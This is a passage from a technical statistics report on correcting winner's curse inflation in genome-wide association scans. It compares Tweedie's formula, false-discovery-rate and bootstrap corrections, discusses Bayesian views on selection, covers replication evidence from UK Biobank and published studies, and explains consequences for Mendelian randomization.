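Most markers have little or no effect, so many statisticians use a prior in which a large share of the effects are exactly zero and the rest are normal. *Power estimation and sample size determination for replication studies* (2016), for example, simulates scans in which 90% of markers have no effect. The best estimate then has two factors:

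E(μ | z) = P(real effect | z) × z × A / (A + 1)

The first factor is the probability that a marker with this score has any effect. In an example from *Selective Inference*, lecture notes by García Rasines, 90% of the effects are zero and 10% are normally distributed with A = 3. The last column below shows the result of using the correct overall variance of the true effects (0.3) but assuming that they all follow a single normal distribution.

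| z | Probability of a real effect | Best estimate | Estimate from a single bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 62% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 96% | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | almost 100% | 4.5 | 1.4 |

Small scores shrink almost to zero, while large ones shrink by only a quarter. Assuming a single bell curve for the true effects would shrink the score of 6 to 1.4, because the many zeros make the curve too narrow. Tweedie's formula avoids this without extra work, since the zeros and the real effects both contribute to p(z).

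### Estimating the slope in a genome scan

Ferguson and colleagues adapted the formula to genome scans in 2013. Forde and colleagues describe their procedure:

1. Divide the range of z-scores into bins of equal width and count the markers in each.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts by Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. The curve consists of cubic pieces joined end to end (a spline), and a statistical criterion decides how flexible it may be.
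3. Take the logarithm of the curve, calculate its slope at each marker's score, and add the slope to the score.

If the curve matched p(z) exactly, no other estimate would have a smaller MSE over all the markers. The correction also doesn't depend on the significance threshold, so readers don't have to guess which cut-off the researchers used, which was a serious difficulty with conditional likelihood. *SumVg* uses the same formula to estimate how much of a trait's variation all the markers in a scan explain together.

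But p(z) has to be estimated, and the estimate is worst in the tails, where the significant markers are. In the scan of a million markers that MRC IEU simulated, the scores ran from −7.0 to 7.3. *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse* (Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues, 2016) divides the range into 120 bins, which would each be 0.12 wide here. The 33 significant markers would then occupy about 28 bins, or roughly one marker per bin. A bin near the centre holds tens of thousands of markers, so chance changes its count by less than 1%, but a bin that should hold one marker often holds none or two. These chance gaps and clusters directly affect the correction, because it depends on the difference between the logarithms of neighbouring counts. If the fitted curve happens to flatten at the end, the top marker gets no correction, and if it bends upwards, the correction makes the estimate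 larger.

Ferguson and colleagues dealt with this by mixing their estimate with the conditional likelihood estimate, weighting each according to the width of its 95% interval. Forde and colleagues disliked combining two such different estimators, so they tried to stabilize the curve instead. One of their changes makes the logarithm of the curve a straight line beyond the tenth-highest and tenth-lowest scores. Because a straight line has a constant slope, the formula shrinks every score beyond that point by the same amount. This would be exactly right if the larger true effects followed an exponential distribution. In an example from Efron, the true effects are exponential with a mean of 1, and the formula subtracts almost exactly 1 from every high score.

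MRC IEU's software makes this change by default, but the tail estimate can still be rough, as its output for a simulated scan shows. Five of the six strongest markers had scores between 6.5 and 7.3, and the software shrank each by 0.26 standard errors. It shrank the sixth, which scored −7.0, by 0.82. The simulation treated positive and negative effects alike, so this difference is estimation error. Both corrections were also too small. The simulation spread a heritability of 0.4 over 10,000 markers in 50,000 people, so A was about 2 among the markers with effects, and somewhat higher for common variants. The normal rule would have shrunk scores this high by about 2 standard errors. MRC IEU suggests that other versions of the method would do better on these data.

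Some of those versions constrain the shape of the curve. Forde and colleagues require it to fall steadily on both sides of its peak, as it should if small effects outnumber large ones. The slope is then never positive at a high positive score, so the correction never enlarges the estimate. The constraint also removes bumps that a few markers would otherwise create by chance. But it doesn't guarantee enough shrinkage, because a nearly flat tail also satisfies it. Other versions limit the flexibility of the curve or allow the counts to vary more than a Poisson model expects.

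Linkage disequilibrium (LD) makes the tails even harder to estimate, because one strong signal can put dozens of correlated markers into neighbouring bins. Bigdeli and colleagues divided the markers into 100 sets, each containing every hundredth marker along the genome. They estimated a curve from each set and averaged the 100 corrections. This improved accuracy when some markers had real effects but reduced it when none did, and it requires estimating 100 curves instead of one.

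### The false-discovery-rate method

Bigdeli and colleagues also proposed a correction that needs no curve at all. They start from an analogy. Researchers who test many markers adjust the p-values upwards, towards 1, to allow for the number of tests. A correction for the winner's curse moves z-scores towards 0. Since a p-value of 1 corresponds to a z-score of 0, Bigdeli and colleagues treat the two adjustments as near equivalents and use the easier one to carry out the other:

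1. Rank the markers by p-value, with the smallest first.
2. Multiply each p-value by the number of markers and divide it by the marker's rank.
3. If a marker further down the list ends up with a smaller adjusted value, use that value instead.
4. Convert the adjusted p-value back into a z-score with the original sign.

Steps 2 and 3 are the standard adjustment for the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported markers. Take a scan of one million markers and a marker with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is a z-score of 5.45. If it ranks first, its adjusted p-value is

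5 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 / 1 = 0.05

and its corrected z-score is 1.96. If it ranks hundredth, the adjusted p-value is 0.0005 and the corrected z-score is about 3.48. (Both figures assume that step 3 changes nothing.) A million markers with no effect would produce 0.05 p-values this small on average. When 100 markers have them, nearly all must be real, and a score of 5.45 needs less correction. A Bonferroni adjustment would ignore the rank and give 1.96 both times.

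Step 3 produces ties. In MRC IEU's simulated scan, the top two markers' scores both dropped from about 7.26 to 5.21, and the next three positive scores, which ranged from 6.54 to 6.57, all dropped to 4.46.

Bigdeli and colleagues defend the method by a principle that lets statisticians adjust an estimate on one scale and then convert it to another. That justifies the conversion in step 4, but not the assumption that an adjusted p-value corresponds to the true effect. Calculating the correction for known priors shows how well that assumption holds. For the prior with 90% zeros, scores of 2, 3, 4 and 6 become 0.5, 1.4, 2.5 and 4.5 in a very large scan, close to the best estimates of 0.3, 1.4, 2.9 and 4.5. For normal effects with A = 1 and no zeros, a score of 6 becomes 3.9, but the best estimate is 3. For high scores in that case, the method keeps roughly the square root of the fraction it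 should keep. The method therefore works best when most markers have no effect, which is also when geneticists would use it.

When unusually many correlated markers in a region carry the same signal, they push one another to higher rank numbers and so get a weaker correction. The method also leaves z-scores above about 37 unchanged because their p-values are too small for the software to handle, but such scores hardly need correcting.

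The method is very fast, and in Bigdeli and colleagues' simulations it usually had a smaller MSE than Tweedie's formula. They also used it to correct the scores from a schizophrenia scan, then doubled the corrected scores to predict which regions would reach significance in a study four times as large. About three-quarters of the predicted regions did.

### Are Bayesian estimates immune to selection?

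Unlike the other corrections, shrinkage towards the right prior needs no adjustment for how researchers chose the marker. The posterior is the distribution of μ given all the data, and the researchers chose the marker by looking at those data, so learning that it ranked first adds no information about μ. The statistician Philip Dawid described this position in 1994, in a passage that García Rasines quotes: "for a Bayesian, the face-value approach is fully valid".

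Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, demonstrated it with a simulation of drug experiments. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew ten true drug effects from a normal distribution with variance 1 and added noise with variance 4. He picked one drug at random in half the runs and the drug with the highest observed result in the other half. In theory, the true effect should average one-fifth of the observed result. When he plotted true effects against observed results, the slopes were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher observed results, but a winner and a random drug with the same observed result had the same true effect on average.

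This is consistent with the proof that no unbiased estimate exists for a selected effect, because that proof concerns repeated scans of a marker whose true effect stays the same, whereas the Bayesian estimate is right on average over markers whose effects vary as the prior describes. Bayesian intervals can still miss the true effect of particular markers. García Rasines gives an example in which the true effects have variance 1, the noise has variance 0.2, and researchers report only positive estimates. Bayesian 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time overall, but they never contain a true value below −0.67, because no positive estimate gives an interval that reaches that low.

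Dawid found the position uncomfortable because a Bayesian with a very wide prior gets almost the same answer as someone who makes no correction, so if the uncorrected estimate is too high, the Bayesian one must be too. He concluded that the standard priors are often unreasonable. In a comment quoted below Senn's (2013) *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, he added that when researchers select what to estimate after seeing the data, sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated".

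Suppose 1,000 independent markers have normally distributed true effects with A = 1. The top score averages about 4.6, while the true effect of the marker with that score averages 2.3. The table shows how a Bayesian's estimates change with the assumed value of A.

| Assumed A | Share of score kept | Average estimate for top marker | MSE, marker chosen in advance | MSE, top marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
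| 0.25 (too narrow) | 20% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 (correct) | 50% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 (too wide) | 90% | 4.1 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

With the correct prior, the mean squared error (MSE) is 0.5 whether or not the marker is a winner. With a prior that is too wide, the top marker's estimate is 4.1, nearly double its true effect. The same prior raises the MSE only from 0.5 to 0.8 for a marker chosen in advance, and the increase is more than ten times as large for the top marker. A prior with unlimited variance amounts here to a strong claim that true effects are so large that luck hardly matters, although such a prior is often described as uninformative.

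Senn (2012) writes in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* that priors which are vague about one particular effect are "infinitely informative about themselves". Someone who states a normal prior with a known mean and variance claims to know how all true effects are distributed, as if they had already seen thousands of them. In an experiment on ten drugs, the estimate for the winning drug doesn't change with the results for the other nine, because they add nothing to that knowledge.

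Senn therefore also considered a prior with two levels, in which drugs belong to classes and drugs in the same class have similar effects. In one of his examples, the best drug scores 3, the other drugs average 1, and the noise has variance 0.5. If the drugs are unrelated, the estimate for the best one is 2, regardless of how many others there are. If all 100 drugs in the class have the same true effect, the estimate is 1.0. If a quarter of the prior variance lies between classes and the rest between drugs in a class, the estimate is 2.2. An experiment with only a few drugs provides little evidence for choosing between these estimates.

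Empirical Bayes partly answers this objection. In the calculation above, the 1,000 scores would have a variance of about 2, not 10, so anyone who checked would reject the assumption that A = 9. A genome scan produces far more estimates than Senn's drug experiment, so we can use it to estimate both the spread and much of the shape of the distribution of true effects. But few markers have the largest effects, so that part of the prior is the hardest to estimate, and the estimates for the winners depend mainly on it. Dawid's warning therefore applies to a genome scan for the same reason that Ferguson and colleagues had trouble with the tails.

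LD creates another gap in the argument, because markers in the same region partly measure one signal. Senn describes a similar case, in which someone measures one drug 200 times, splits the measurements into ten groups of 20, and reports the group with the highest average. A Bayesian must allow for this choice, because the other nine averages are also evidence about the drug. The methods in this section correct each marker from its own score and the overall distribution, without using its neighbours, so they don't fully protect against the bias from picking the strongest marker in a region.

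Whether a Bayesian needs to correct for selection can also depend on what the researchers want to estimate. García Rasines illustrates this distinction, which comes from Yekutieli (2012), with a school whose students enter university only if their exam grades are high enough. Suppose researchers see only the admitted students' grades. To estimate the average ability of the whole school, they must allow for the missing students by dividing the likelihood by the probability of admission, just as conditional likelihood divides by power, before combining it with the prior. To estimate each admitted student's ability, they should not make this correction, because strong students are more likely to be admitted, and adjusting the prior for that cancels the division. Markers in a genome scan are like the individual students, since each has its own effect and those with large effects are selected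 more often.

Estimating the prior this way requires the low scores as well as the high ones. Geneticists often publish the results for every marker, but medical papers tend to report only their notable findings. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, used 326,060 z-scores from the abstracts of medical papers published between 2000 and 2018. They had to model the selective reporting before they could estimate the distribution. They also ignored the signs of the scores, because a positive score need not mean that a treatment helped, and researchers may choose the direction of a comparison after seeing the result.

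## How the corrections fare against repeat studies

Researchers can test a correction by simulating a scan whose true effects they know, or by measuring the same markers again in other people. For both tests, statisticians disagree about whether success means no bias or a small error.

### Unbiased or accurate?

Bowden and Dudbridge prioritize unbiased estimates, even if this increases error somewhat. Perry and Witten also want a guarantee for the selected marker, but for tests and confidence intervals. A 5% test should reject the null hypothesis for at most 5% of selected markers with no effect, and a 95% interval should still contain the true effect 95% of the time after selection.

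The method needs only p-values. In its default form, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and splits each p-value p into two pieces, √p and √p × U. A coin toss decides which piece the researcher uses to select markers. If a marker has no effect, the two pieces are independent, so the other piece works like a p-value from new subjects.

The split makes markers harder to select at a strict threshold. If a marker has a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, its selection piece passes the genome-wide threshold about once in 9,000 draws, and only a p-value below 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is certain to pass. An earlier method by Sood avoids the random draw and selects on the whole p-value, but it treats a marker as reliable only if the p-value is below a twentieth of the threshold, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

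A guarantee of this kind suits someone who will act on a single marker, but someone who will use a whole list of effects usually cares more about how far the estimates are from the truth. Forde and colleagues judged the corrections mainly by mean squared error (MSE), which suits that purpose, and reported the average bias as a secondary result.

### Eight simulated traits

Forde and colleagues tested the corrections on the simulated scans of a million markers described at the start of the report. Samples had 30,000 or 300,000 people, heritability was 0.3 or 0.8, and 0.1% or 1% of the markers had real effects. The team simulated each of the eight combinations 100 times. To imitate linkage disequilibrium (LD), they arranged the markers in blocks of 100, with a correlation of about 0.98 between neighbours and about 0.4 between markers 50 places apart.

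At the genome-wide threshold, conditional likelihood usually left a larger error than no correction, especially with 300,000 people. A larger scan has more high-power markers among its hits, and conditional likelihood tends to make the effect estimates for those markers less accurate.

The choice of performance measure matters most when power is low. With 30,000 people and effects at 1% of the markers, conditional likelihood performed well when judged by average bias. In other settings it often overcorrected, making estimates of positive effects too small on average.

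The bootstrap from published results was among the best methods in all eight settings and cut the root mean squared error by 15% on average. The false-discovery-rate method performed similarly. With 300,000 people, three versions of Tweedie's formula did well and two did worse, one of them partly because the curve fitting sometimes failed to converge. All the corrections made much less difference with 300,000 people than with 30,000, because there was less inflation to remove.

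### One half of UK Biobank against the other

To test the corrections on real data, Forde and colleagues randomly split about 333,000 unrelated UK Biobank participants of European ancestry into two halves. In each half, they ran association scans for body mass index (BMI), height and type 2 diabetes, using 7.9 million markers. Each half served once as the discovery scan and once as the replication.

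The replication estimates have their own chance error, which would make every method look worse than it is. Forde and colleagues therefore subtracted the expected size of that error:

estimated MSE = average of (corrected estimate − replication estimate)² − average of (replication standard error)²

The result can be negative, because the actual error in a particular replication may be smaller than expected. The table gives the estimated MSE at the genome-wide threshold, in units of 0.00001. The columns for each trait use the same two halves with their roles swapped.

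| Method | BMI 1 | BMI 2 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Diabetes 1 | Diabetes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65 | 148 | 142 | 206 | 641 | 358 |
| Conditional likelihood, maximum | 167 | 162 | 457 | 408 | 811 | 217 |
| Conditional likelihood, mean | 71 | 65 | 285 | 239 | 1,004 | 116 |
| Conditional likelihood, average of the two | 108 | 103 | 355 | 303 | 903 | 159 |
| Tweedie's formula, straight tails | 36 | 58 | 109 | 146 | 2,354 | 371 |
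| Tweedie's formula, steadily falling curve | 33 | 58 | 116 | 141 | 719 | 252 |
| Bootstrap | 33 | 57 | 111 | 148 | 1,964 | −40 |
| False discovery rate | 39 | 56 | 115 | 149 | 2,390 | −130 |

For height, all three conditional likelihood estimates were worse than no correction, and the maximum about doubled the error or more. In one of the BMI scans, the mean cut the error by more than half.

The bootstrap cut the mean squared error (MSE) by 49% and 61% for BMI, and by 22% and 28% for height, an average of 40%. For comparison, it cut the root mean squared error by 15% in the simulations, which is equivalent to a cut of roughly 28% in the MSE.

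The bootstrap has only a tiny lead for these two traits, although Forde and colleagues call it the dominant method. The steadily falling version of Tweedie's formula also reduces the error by 40% on average, the straight-tailed version by 39%, and the false-discovery-rate method by 37%. Swapping the halves changes the uncorrected error for BMI from 65 to 148, so a different random split could easily change the methods' ranking. Forde and colleagues conclude that none of the methods has a clear advantage and leave the choice to personal preference.

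At a looser threshold, p below 5 × 10⁻⁴, where there is more inflation to remove, every method improved on the uncorrected estimates in all six scans. The bootstrap, Tweedie and false-discovery-rate methods cut the mean squared error by an average of 65% to just over 70%.

### What went wrong with diabetes

Only 31 markers passed the genome-wide threshold in the first diabetes scan, compared with about 70,000 for height. Twenty-nine of the 31 had larger effects in the replication than in the discovery scan, so shrinking their estimates moved them further from the replication estimates. The bootstrap tripled the estimated error, and the false-discovery-rate method nearly quadrupled it.

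The 31 markers were far from independent. When Forde and colleagues removed correlated markers, only two were left in the first diabetes scan and four in the second. In one of the BMI scans, every marker with a z-score above 15 had a larger effect in the replication, but these markers were all in strong LD and represented one signal.

In the second diabetes scan, all 76 significant markers had smaller effects in the replication, and the corrections looked excellent. The two scans use the same halves, so a single region whose association happened to be stronger in the second half could explain both results. The negative errors in the last column also suggest that there were few signals, because the replication's chance errors could not average out.

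Forde and colleagues advise having at least 30 independent significant signals before relying on the bootstrap, Tweedie's formula or the false-discovery-rate method. A small calculation makes that number plausible. Suppose true effects are normal with variance A = 9. The right correction then shrinks a z-score of 6 to 5.4. This brings a single marker's estimate closer to the truth only 62% of the time. The correction reduces the total squared error 67% of the time for two such markers and 96% of the time for 30.

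When a scan has only two signals, a well-calibrated correction is still more likely than not to come closer to the repeat study's results than the uncorrected estimates do, but it will often do worse. It is also less likely to be well calibrated, because a scan with few signals contains little information about how large the real effects tend to be.

Removing correlated markers made most corrections beat the naive estimate for diabetes too. On the reduced data, two versions of Tweedie's formula and the false-discovery-rate method cut the estimated MSE by more than half on average over the six scans. One of the six results is based on only two markers and another on only four, so those two deserve little weight.

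### How many failed replications does the winner's curse explain?

Geneticists also disagree about why so many published associations fail to replicate. If inflated estimates led researchers to expect too many replications, corrected estimates should predict about as many as occurred. Palmer and Pe'er (2017) tested this in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, using published studies of quantitative traits (those measured on a scale, such as height).

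Palmer and Pe'er found 332 papers that had attempted replication, but only 100 met their requirements. At least 58% of the papers they collected left out information needed to check the claimed replications. From the 100 papers, they took 1,652 independent loci (positions in the genome), with no two from the same paper within a million DNA letters of each other. They picked a random marker at each locus instead of the strongest, which may have reduced ranking bias.

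For each locus, they corrected the effect with the formula for the maximum of the conditional likelihood. From the corrected effect and the sample size of the replication, they calculated the probability that the replication would give p below 0.05, then added up these probabilities. They could not use a method that needs the whole scan because some papers reported only a single marker.

The uncorrected estimates predicted 1,498 replications and the corrected estimates predicted 888, but 793 occurred. The uncorrected estimates were therefore too high by 705, and the correction removed 610 of that excess, or 87%. The remaining gap of 95 was too large to be explained by chance.

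Palmer and Pe'er traced the shortfall in replication partly to differences in ancestry. In 13 papers, the replication sample had a different continental ancestry from the discovery sample, so differences in linkage disequilibrium could weaken the associations. In these papers, the strongest tenth of the loci replicated less often than predicted, even though low power is least likely to explain failures at those loci.

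Another 48 papers gave a single sample size for all markers. Large studies combine many cohorts, some of which lack data on some markers, so the true number of people differs from marker to marker. If a paper states twice the true number, a replication that appears to have 80% power really has about 51%.

That left 39 papers with 707 loci. The stricter test in the table uses a significance threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of loci tested for replication in each paper.

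| Papers | Replication test | Predicted after correction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | p < 0.05 | 888 | 793 |
| All 100 | stricter | 610 | 519 |
| 39 with matched ancestry and accurate sample sizes | p < 0.05 | 458 | 457 |
| 39 with matched ancestry and accurate sample sizes | stricter | 316 | 304 |

Predictions can appear to fit a smaller subset better because a test on less data has less power to detect a discrepancy. Palmer and Pe'er checked for this by drawing random subsets with the same power, and the improvement was greater than the smaller number of loci would explain. When they went back to using the inaccurate maximum sample sizes for the 39 papers, the predictions no longer fitted. The misfit was borderline for the ordinary test (p = 0.0495) but clear for the stricter one (p = 0.0002).

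### Accurate totals from inaccurate estimates

The formula that predicted 458 replications when 457 occurred also did worst for height in the UK Biobank comparison. Both results can be true because errors in opposite directions cancel in a total but not in a mean squared error.

The table shows how the cancellation works when the replication is as large as the discovery scan. The last column gives the average predicted chance of replication across all scores that pass the genome-wide threshold, with each chance calculated from the corrected effect.

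| True μ | Actual chance of p < 0.05 | Average predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 28% |
| 2 | 52% | 41% |
| 4 | 98% | 61% |
| 7 | 100% | 96% |

The correction makes false positives look too likely to replicate and real effects too unlikely, but these errors can cancel out across a list of markers. In a list of 16 markers with no effect and 10 with μ = 4, an average of 10.6 will replicate, and the corrected estimates also predict about 10.6. But the predicted chance of replication is 23 percentage points too high for each false positive and 37 points too low for each real effect.

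Real lists are rarely this balanced, and a list made up mostly of real effects should replicate more often than the correction predicts. *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies* (Zou et al., 2022) found this pattern in simulations, where the formula underpredicted replication by more as the true effects grew larger.

In *Genome-wide association study of cerebellar volume*, Tissink, de Lange and colleagues (2022) held back 3,906 UK Biobank participants from a discovery scan of 27,486 to test replication. After a winner's curse correction, they expected 13 of their 37 leading markers to replicate at p below 0.05, but 20 did, more than two standard deviations above the prediction.

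The corrected estimates still help predict which individual loci will replicate. When a locus that replicated in the 39 papers is paired with one that did not, the corrected prediction gives the replicated locus the higher chance of replication about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the naive prediction. But Palmer and Pe'er warn that calculations for single loci are "somewhat unreliable", partly because papers round their published figures.

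### Differences between studies

Zou and colleagues doubted that the winner's curse explains so much. They reanalysed the same 100 papers with a model in which each study's effects are the sum of a shared genetic effect and a study-specific one, which might come from a different questionnaire or an uncorrected difference in ancestry. If the two studies have n people each, a marker that scores z in the first should on average score this in the second:

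z × nσ_g² / (nσ_g² + nσ_c² + 1)

The shared genetic effects have variance σ_g², the study-specific effects in the discovery scan have variance σ_c², and the 1 is the variance of the sampling noise. Without the σ_c² term, this is the normal shrinkage rule from the previous section.

Zou and colleagues counted 726 replications, defined as results with p below 0.05 and the same direction of effect as in the original study. A model that accounted only for the winner's curse predicted 973, while one that also included study-specific effects predicted 762. The models differed most for a scan of height in African American women, where the first predicted that 56% of the markers would replicate and the second predicted 18%, which matched the observed share.

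This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zou and colleagues estimated the study-specific variance from the same replication results they used to test the model. Palmer and Pe'er's correction used no replication results. The fuller model also assumes that true effects follow a single normal distribution, which describes a genome scan poorly, and some of what it attributes to differences between studies may instead come from that poor fit.

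The two teams also disagree about ancestry. Zou and colleagues looked at 21 of the studies with at least 20,000 people in the discovery scan, and found replication rates from 13% to 94%. Matching the ancestry made no significant difference, and neither the number of cohorts nor the sample size explained the spread. The largest estimated study-specific share, 69%, was for a scan of diet in which the cohorts had used different questionnaires, two cohorts were all female and one was all male. Neither team's result settles the question, because one rests on 21 studies and the other on 13 mismatched papers. Palmer and Pe'er concede that ancestry and sample-size reporting may reflect some other difference between the papers.

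Two recent studies, *Ratio-Driven Lipoprotein Mapping Refines Genetic Pathways of Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) and a scan of recessive effects, show how much the outcome can vary. Both tested their findings in people of different ancestry from the discovery sample. In the first, 140 of 163 associations with blood lipoprotein traits (86%) replicated in an ethnically diverse sample. All 163 had an estimated power above 80%, but the estimates came from random subsets of the discovery sample, which share its chance overestimates of effect size. The true power was probably lower, which makes the replication rate more impressive.

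*Widespread recessive effects on common diseases* (2025) reports a scan of 44,000 British Pakistanis and Bangladeshis for variants that affect disease only when a person carries two copies. The researchers expected 129 of 133 loci to replicate in FinnGen, a large Finnish study, but only 30 did. They suggest that the genome-wide threshold was too lenient for the number of diseases they tested. Observed replications were 23% of the expected number across all the loci and 44% among those that passed a stricter cut-off, so false positives explain part of the shortfall but probably not all of it.

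### Do larger samples make correction unnecessary?

Some geneticists regard the winner's curse as a problem of small studies that larger samples will solve, and the high replication rates of recent scans support this view. In *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021) compared earlier scans of nine traits with later scans of the same traits in UK Biobank. Of 6,289 markers that passed the genome-wide threshold in the earlier scans, 5,343 (85%) had the same direction of effect in UK Biobank and again passed that threshold, which is much stricter than p < 0.05.

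The rate was 95% for quantitative traits and 58% for diseases. Asthma (56%) and eczema (53%) account for the low disease rate, while coronary artery disease, the only other disease compared, reached 94%. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis suggest that medical records define some diseases inconsistently. They describe no step to remove correlated markers, so a few genomic regions may largely determine each rate, and the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

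Their figures for effect sizes are less useful. They report that odds ratios fell by 16.4% between the scans, with a 95% interval of "82.8% to 84.4%". That interval is evidently for the regression coefficient, which is about 0.836, so the interval for the fall is 15.6% to 17.2%.

The subgroup results show that the reported percentage changes do not measure how large the winner's curse was. Odds ratios reportedly fell by 13.6% for diseases and rose by 10.9% for quantitative traits, yet the fall for all traits together was larger than either change. If the coefficients measured the average ratio of new effects to old ones, the combined figure would have to lie between the two. The regression line must therefore have had an intercept, and its slope describes how differences between markers carry over from one scan to the next. For example, if odds ratios of 1.10 and 1.20 fell to 1.05 and 1.15,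 the slope would be 1, which O'Sullivan and Ioannidis would read as no change.

The UK Biobank height scans are a better test, because height is one of the easiest traits to study and each half had about 166,000 people. Between 64% and 68% of the significant markers had smaller effects in the replication, compared with the 50% expected from unbiased estimates. About 18% were too high by more than 1.96 standard errors, compared with roughly 8% if the scan and the replication differed only by chance. The bootstrap still cut the estimated MSE by about a quarter. The inflation is modest in a scan this large, but worth correcting when the correction takes minutes.

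Larger scans also bring weaker markers over the threshold. According to *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases* (2024), a scan of height in 5.4 million people found 12,111 independent markers and accounted for nearly all of the heritability from common variants in Europeans. In a sample that large, a common marker can pass the threshold with an estimated effect of about 0.004 standard deviations of height, so inflation in the weakest markers' estimates matters less, though it is no smaller in relative terms.

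New findings tend to be the least reliable results of a large scan. In *Beyond volume* (2025), a study of brain shape, 11 of 36 associations with newly discovered markers replicated after adjustment for multiple tests, compared with 65 of the other 112 associations. The replication sample had only 4,961 people, so low statistical power accounts for some of the failures in both groups.

Even the largest studies have low power to detect the effects of rare variants. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026) checked its results in All of Us, an American health study with 225,515 usable participants. At p below 0.05, 47 of 53 common variants and 90 of 119 rarer ones replicated. None of the seven variants with ten or fewer copies in the discovery sample did. With ten copies, the standard error is about 0.3 standard deviations of the trait, so an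 estimate has to reach about 1.7 standard deviations to pass the usual threshold. An effect half that size would be enormous by the standards of human genetics, but it would still nearly always be missed, and it would be greatly overstated when found.

Researchers with very large samples still correct for winner's curse. *Population-scale gene-based analysis of whole-genome sequencing provides insights into metabolic health* (2025) applies Forde and colleagues' bootstrap before calculating the power of a replication. *Associations between common genetic variants and income* (2025) reports that, after correction, one more copy of the variant at its median lead marker is associated with 0.3% more income.

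Adding subjects also doesn't reduce the differences between studies. In Zou and colleagues' formula, a larger n makes the sampling noise negligible, but the genetic variance σ_g² and the study-specific variance σ_c² grow at the same rate. If σ_c² is a quarter of σ_g², the score in a replication of the same size will average at most 80% of the discovery score, however many people take part.

One such difference is who volunteers. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* (2025) compares ordinary UK Biobank scans with scans that weight participants to correct for uneven volunteering. The genetic correlation between the two versions was 0.99 for height and BMI, but 0.80 for breast cancer and 0.66 for type 1 diabetes. The weighting made effects larger. Volunteer bias can therefore hide some of the winner's curse, because it lowers estimates while the winner's curse raises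 them. Correcting only for the winner's curse would then move some estimates further from their values in the general population.

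## What inflated effects do to causal estimates and risk scores

Researchers often use the effects from a genome scan in another calculation, where inflated effects can distort the result. Some correct each effect first, and others design the second calculation so that selection can't bias it. The two approaches have competed mainly in Mendelian randomization, which estimates causal effects, while methods for predicting disease have moved towards correcting every effect.

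### Mendelian randomization

Heavier people have more heart disease, but poverty or smoking could affect both weight and the heart. Mendelian randomization uses genetic markers as natural experiments to separate cause from coincidence. Chance determines which variants a parent passes on, so people with a variant that raises body mass index (BMI) resemble people whom a trial has randomly assigned to a slightly higher BMI. Here BMI is the exposure and heart disease is the outcome. For one marker,

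causal effect = marker's effect on the outcome / marker's effect on the exposure

The marker must affect the outcome only through the exposure. This is the most disputed assumption, because many markers affect several traits (pleiotropy).

Suppose a marker raises BMI by 0.10 units and the log odds of heart disease by 0.008. The ratio is 0.08 per unit of BMI. If selection inflates the BMI effect to 0.15, the ratio falls to 0.053. If selection inflates the heart disease effect to 0.012 instead, the ratio rises to 0.12.

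The second error can occur even though researchers choose markers for their effect on BMI. If they search for markers in the same people who supply the heart disease data, carriers of some variant may happen to include more smokers or people with poor diets. Chance then raises the marker's estimated effects on both BMI and heart disease.

Let β be the causal effect, γ the marker's true effect on the exposure, and e the error in the estimate of γ. Let κ be the slope of the outcome on the exposure in ordinary observational data. When both effects come from the same people, the error in the outcome effect averages κe, so the ratio is roughly

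(βγ + κe) / (γ + e) = β × γ/(γ + e) + κ × e/(γ + e)

This is a weighted average of the causal effect and the observational association, which Mendelian randomization was meant to avoid. If the outcome effect is estimated in different people, the κ term disappears and the estimate moves towards zero.

In *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse on estimates* (2022), Jiang, Gill and colleagues measured these biases with the 100 three-way splits of UK Biobank described at the start of the report. They always searched for BMI markers in the first third. The estimates are changes in the log odds of coronary artery disease per unit of BMI.

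| BMI effects from | Heart disease effects from | Median estimate | Difference from top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second third | Last third | 0.083 | |
| First third | Second third | 0.072 | −13% |
| Second third | First third | 0.095 | +15% |
| Second third | Second third | 0.091 | +10% |
| First third | First third | 0.086 | +4% |

In the last row, the biases largely cancelled out. Every analysis still found that higher BMI raises the risk of heart disease. Jiang and colleagues consider inflated outcome effects the more serious problem because they can produce a false positive. An inflated exposure effect can't do this by itself, since the ratio is zero whenever the outcome effect is zero, however large the exposure effect.

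### How selection worsens the bias from weak markers

Noise in the exposure effects biases the causal estimate even without selection. The standard method, inverse-variance weighting (IVW), combines many markers by

estimate = Σ(Γ̂γ̂/s²) / Σ(γ̂²/s²)

where Γ̂ and γ̂ are a marker's estimated effects on the outcome and exposure, and s is the standard error of Γ̂. The squared effects in the denominator are too large on average, for the same reason that squaring inflated the variance explained by a QTL. If the outcome data come from other people, IVW recovers only μ²/(μ² + 1) of the causal effect, where μ is again the marker's true effect on the exposure in standard errors. Geneticists call this weak instrument bias.

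If researchers also select markers in the exposure scan, the share becomes μ × E[Z | Z > c] / E[Z² | Z > c]. The formulas from earlier sections give these values at the genome-wide threshold:

| True μ | Share recovered, separate selection sample | Share recovered, same sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 68% |
| 5.45 | 97% | 86% |
| 7 | 98% | 97% |

Selection also makes markers look stronger than they are. Researchers judge a marker's strength by its F-statistic, which is roughly the squared z-score. For a marker with μ = 4, the F-statistic averages 17 without selection, but 35 when the marker passes the threshold.

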